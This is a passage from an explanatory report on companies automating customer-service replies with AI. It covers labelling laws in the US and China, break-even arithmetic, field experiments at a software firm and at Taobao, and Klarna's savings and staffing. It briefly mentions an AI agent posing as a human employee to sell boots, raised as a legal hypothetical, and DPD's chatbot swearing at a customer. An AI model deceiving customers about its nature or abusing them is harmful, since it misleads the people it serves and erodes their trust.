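No general federal law appears to require companies to label AI replies to customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include telling a customer that an AI agent is a person if that affects what the customer buys. Failing to mention the AI is less clearly deceptive. The commission's rule against impersonating businesses, in force since 2024, targets the fraudsters behind fake support accounts, not the companies they imitate.

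California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers only certain kinds of deception. It bans using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A company isn't liable under this law if it clearly discloses the bot. An AI agent that pretends to be a satisfied employee while selling boots could break the law. The same agent might not break it by sending a customer a returns link, because it isn't trying to sell them anything.

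The law defines a bot as an online account where all or nearly all posts are not the result of a person. If an employee approves every reply, the account probably isn't a bot. A company account that posts thousands of automatic replies and a few written by employees is harder to classify.

Maine and Utah use different tests. Under a 2025 Maine law, a business can't use a chatbot in a way that might lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a person, unless it clearly tells them otherwise. This applies even if the business doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Utah requires businesses in ordinary consumer transactions to disclose that they are using generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Neither law seems aimed at replies that an employee has read and sent, since the customer is then dealing with a person.

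#### China

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, base the duty to label on the content itself rather than on who is talking to whom. Services that generate human-like text generally have to add a visible label to the text or display one in the chat window. They must also put a hidden marker in the file's data. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform has to declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling tool.

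The measures contain no general exemption for text that an employee has approved. A shop that posts an AI-drafted apology on Weibo therefore probably has to declare it as AI-generated, even if someone checked every word. It is less clear how much an employee must rewrite before the text no longer counts as AI-generated. Platforms have to look for undeclared AI content and can label it as suspected AI, so customers may see that label even if the shop declares nothing.

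## Does automating replies pay?

Automating replies pays if the labour it saves is worth more than the customers it drives away, but nobody seems to have measured both at the same company. Field experiments show that AI saves some labour, though usually less than companies announce. All of this evidence comes from private chats or companies' own reports, so it doesn't measure how public replies affect onlookers.

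### A break-even example

Automating replies saves a company labour and lets it answer messages it would otherwise have ignored. It has to weigh those gains against the cost of software, supervision and errors, and the sales it loses when customers leave or onlookers decide not to buy.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee's reply costs Dana's shop $5, an AI reply costs $1.50 including software and supervision, and a customer is worth $200 in future profit. Over 10,000 replies to different customers, AI saves the shop $35,000, which equals the future profit from 175 customers. The saving is therefore gone if 175 of the 10,000 customers (1.75%) leave who would have stayed if an employee had answered.

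The threshold depends heavily on what a customer is worth. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a figure for cheap purchases. On the large international shopping platform it studied, shoppers who bought something after asking a question spent $27 on average. If the seller keeps 20% of that as profit and the customer would not have bought again, losing the customer costs $5.40.

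| Type of customer | Future profit | Extra departures that cancel a $3.50 saving |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap purchase | $5.40 | 65% |
| Regular shoe buyer | $200 | 1.75% |
| Long-term contract | $5,000 | 0.07% |

A seller of phone cases could therefore save money even if its automated replies were bad, at least if nobody but the customer read them. A company that sells long contracts would lose what it saved if seven more customers in every 10,000 left.

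Other costs reduce the share of customers the shop can afford to lose. If 30% of AI replies lead to another conversation with an employee, at $5 each, the saving per reply falls from $3.50 to $2, and that share falls to 1%. Errors usually cost less per reply than these follow-up conversations. One payment the size of Air Canada's C$812 for every 1,000 replies would add about C$0.81 to the cost of each reply.

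Onlookers could matter more. If 100 people read each public reply and one in every 10,000 readers decides not to become a customer worth $200, the shop loses an average of $2 per reply. Good replies could just as easily bring in customers, as the Beijing restaurant trial suggests.

An AI reply to a message the shop would otherwise have ignored saves no labour and costs $1.50. Such replies pay for themselves only if at least 0.75% of all customers who get one stay because of it ($1.50 ÷ $200).

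Companies will find it hard to tell whether they are above or below the threshold. If 20% of customers normally leave within a year, the shop would have to assign about 8,500 customers to AI and 8,500 to employees for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.75-point rise in departures. The company with $5,000 contracts would need more than five million customers in each group to detect a 0.07-point rise, so it will almost certainly have to decide without knowing whether automation would push it past the threshold.

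### What AI suggestions save

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known estimate of labour savings. It studied 5,172 support workers, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses for a large software company. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies during live chats and linked to technical documents.

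The company gave 1,636 of the workers access, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It could train only a few people at a time, so colleagues on the same team started on different dates. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had the tool with those who didn't have it yet or never got it.

With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues an hour, about 2.27 instead of 1.97. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once. The share of issues they resolved rose only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a rise that could be due to chance.

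The least skilled fifth of workers gained the most, resolving 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. People who had used the tool for a few months still worked faster when it broke down, so some of the gain came from learning.

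Customers also treated the workers better. The tone of their messages, which software rated from −1 to 1, improved by 0.18 points, about half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from roughly 6% of chats. But customers' answers to satisfaction surveys hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring for the break-even calculation, since it gives no sign that the tool drove customers away.

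At a hypothetical labour cost of $20 an hour, the cost of resolving an issue would fall from $10.15 to $8.81, a saving of $1.34 before paying for the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues in 12% fewer hours, although a 15% rise in output per hour implies about 13%.

The AI in this study made suggestions to workers but never answered a customer itself, so the study doesn't measure full automation. Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions on average and could discard the bad ones. This avoided some of the risk of automation, but the company still had to pay someone to handle every chat.

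Even the time that suggestions save varies a lot between companies. In the Taobao experiment by Ni and colleagues, access to AI suggestions shortened chats by about 1%, compared with 8.5% at the software company. A Taobao chat lasts about eight minutes, whereas the software company's chats averaged 43 minutes before it introduced the tool, so there was much more time to save.

### When AI answers customers itself

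A later experiment at Taobao, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), did test AI that answers customers. It followed 647 support workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the other 345 answered everything themselves. Supervisors could take over a chat at any time, and monitoring software transferred chats to them if the conversation seemed to be going wrong.

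Chats that the AI was allowed to handle ended about 15% sooner, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, but it became statistically significant when the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day.

The AI saved little labour in Alibaba's trial. Only 5.8% of all chats were standard enough for the AI, and employees had to take over 65% of those it handled. Based on the employees' share of each transferred chat, people still did roughly 40% of the conversation in the AI's chats. The AI therefore took over only about 3.5% of all conversation, and employees also spent time supervising it. Alibaba paid workers for these chats whether or not the AI did the work, so the trial itself can't have saved much in wages.

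Customers with non-standard problems gave ratings 0.09 points higher, a benefit of the AI that a count of its replies would miss because employees answered these customers from start to finish. Employees switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the AI had taken over some of their other work. Because non-standard chats were much more common than standard ones, average ratings across all chats did not fall.

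Wang and colleagues also compared the AI's chats with similar chats that employees handled alone. The table gives their estimates, with the durations converted from logarithms. Their paper reports the logarithms as percentages, so it gives the largest time saving as 65% when it should be 48%.

| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Chat duration | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
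| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Employee stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Software handed over an upset customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |

Chats with a late handover took 50% longer and still left customers unhappy, but part of that result comes from which customers are being compared. The last row contains only customers who became upset, while the matched chats include many who stayed calm. Upset customers would probably have given lower ratings to an employee too. The overall drop of 0.41 points is more reliable because it comes from the random assignment.

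None of these figures measures how many customers stopped using Taobao, so we can't use them in the break-even formula. Agents can also do more now than in 2024, so a company could probably hand over a larger share of its chats to them.

The shopping-platform study had a more favourable result because the alternative to AI was no service at all. In September and October 2023, the platform randomly divided 44,614 people who had questions about its own products before buying into two groups. One group got an automatic message saying customer service was unavailable. The other got a generative AI chatbot, with no employees involved, and spent 16.3% more. Across the platform's AI experiments, Fang and colleagues found no sign of more returns or lower product ratings.

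The gain was only about $0.27 per person who asked a question, because most of them bought nothing. If the platform kept 20% of that, it would earn about five cents per person, so the chatbot would pay for itself within two months only if it cost less than that. Repeat purchases would raise the break-even cost. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform and a third was its employee, although random assignment limits how much that could affect the result.

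### Klarna's savings and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made the most famous claims about replacing support staff with AI. In a February 2024 press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, it said that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

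Klarna had reasons to present the results favourably. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told OpenAI's Sam Altman he wanted Klarna to be its "favorite guinea pig", and the company was reportedly talking to banks about a stock-market listing, according to Fortune (2024). Chats also weren't randomly assigned to the assistant or employees, so if the assistant took the easy questions, its chats would have been shorter anyway. Neither randomised experiment at Taobao found fewer repeat contacts overall.

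In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began testing a system in which support workers work remotely and, like Uber drivers, log in when they want to work.

Klarna hired the new workers because it had changed its mind about how good its human support needed to be, not to take work back from the AI. It hoped they would replace the few thousand people it employed through outsourcing companies, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. The AI still handled two-thirds of inquiries, CX Dive reported, and Klarna kept automating other support work. Many headlines went too far in treating the hiring as proof that the AI had failed.

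The savings Klarna later reported were substantial but not enormous. The Information found a figure of $39 million for 2024 in Klarna's listing documents and called the savings "pitifully small". In November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the AI assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. If the $60 million was the total since launch, savings had slowed to $21 million in the first nine months of 2025, but if it was an annual rate, they had grown by about half.

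Klarna's figures allow a rough version of the break-even calculation. In 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. If it handled that many each month in 2024, the $39 million works out to $2.50 per errand, or $1.40 per conversation if it kept up the 2.3 million conversations of its first month.

Klarna (2026) reports average revenue of $34 per active customer, apparently over a year. About 37% of the company's revenue, or $12.60 per customer, remains after direct transaction costs. Suppose a typical customer would stay another five years and has one conversation with the assistant. Klarna would lose what it saved by automating those conversations if an extra 2% to 4% of those customers left. A bank that earns hundreds of dollars a year from each customer would lose its saving if a much smaller share left.

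By November 2026, Klarna was expanding its use of AI with a new assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage, open to a small group of early users. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that the assistant is meant to handle returns and bookings as well as shopping. Klarna's third-quarter revenue was 12% higher than a year earlier, and its net loss had narrowed to $65 million. Those results cover lending, advertising and everything else the company does, so they can't show whether its automated support pays.

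### Other companies' claims

DPD's reversal was simpler, since it switched off the AI part of its chatbot after the swearing incident. Other companies kept going. Alibaba gave its AI agent to all the relevant workers the day after the 2024 trial ended, almost certainly before it had finished analysing the results. The shopping platform went from a handful of uses of generative AI in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025. These expansions suggest that managers found the tools worthwhile, but they may have been responding to competitors or expecting later versions to improve.

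Software vendors' return-on-investment figures deserve more suspicion, because a vendor profits from a high number and often chooses what to count. A common way to inflate the figure is to multiply the number of conversations that no employee joined by the cost of an employee's reply. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 customers never reached an employee, so at $5 per reply a vendor could advertise a saving of $400.

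But the AI costs $150 for all 100 conversations, and the 15 customers who came back because their problem wasn't solved cost another $75 if employees help them. That leaves $175. Another 25 customers gave up. If one of them was worth $200 to the shop and never bought there again, the shop has lost money overall. A buyer should ask the vendor what happened to those 25.

### What happens to support jobs

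Klarna's "853 full-time employees" measures work done by software, not how many people lost their jobs. The measure is also fairly loose. In the first month, Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations with the work of 700 employees, or about 3,300 each. At 1.3 million errands a month, 853 employees would handle about 1,500 each. An errand may take several conversations, or the assistant may have moved on to harder cases, but a reader can't tell from the headline number.

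Klarna's workforce shrank from about 5,500 in 2022 to below 3,000 in 2025 while its quarterly revenue more than doubled, according to Computer Weekly. The company largely stopped replacing people who left. Much of this reduction probably had little to do with customer service, because many of Klarna's support workers were employed by outside companies. Klarna's headcount excludes those workers, so it wouldn't reflect any jobs they lost to the assistant.

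At the software company, AI suggestions may have helped newer workers stay in their jobs. Among those with less than six months' experience, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this result is less certain than their main findings. They cite estimates that replacing a US support worker costs $10,000 to $20,000. At those costs, a 10-point drop would save $1,000 to $2,000 per new worker. The saving would be smaller in the Philippines.

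The researchers couldn't observe whether the company later hired fewer people. If customers ask the same number of questions, the company needs fewer hours of work. If faster, better service leads more people to ask for help, it may need as many workers as before, though that is less likely when AI answers the extra questions itself.

People who run companies' social media accounts usually do more than answer complaints, and AI is starting to affect their other work too. Gastmann and Bastos (2025), in *Strategising with generative AI*, interviewed 20 social media professionals and then had ChatGPT write marketing strategies for two companies. They judged the results to be high quality. This weakens the assumption that employees freed from answering comments will move on to planning campaigns, although the study didn't test replies or count jobs.
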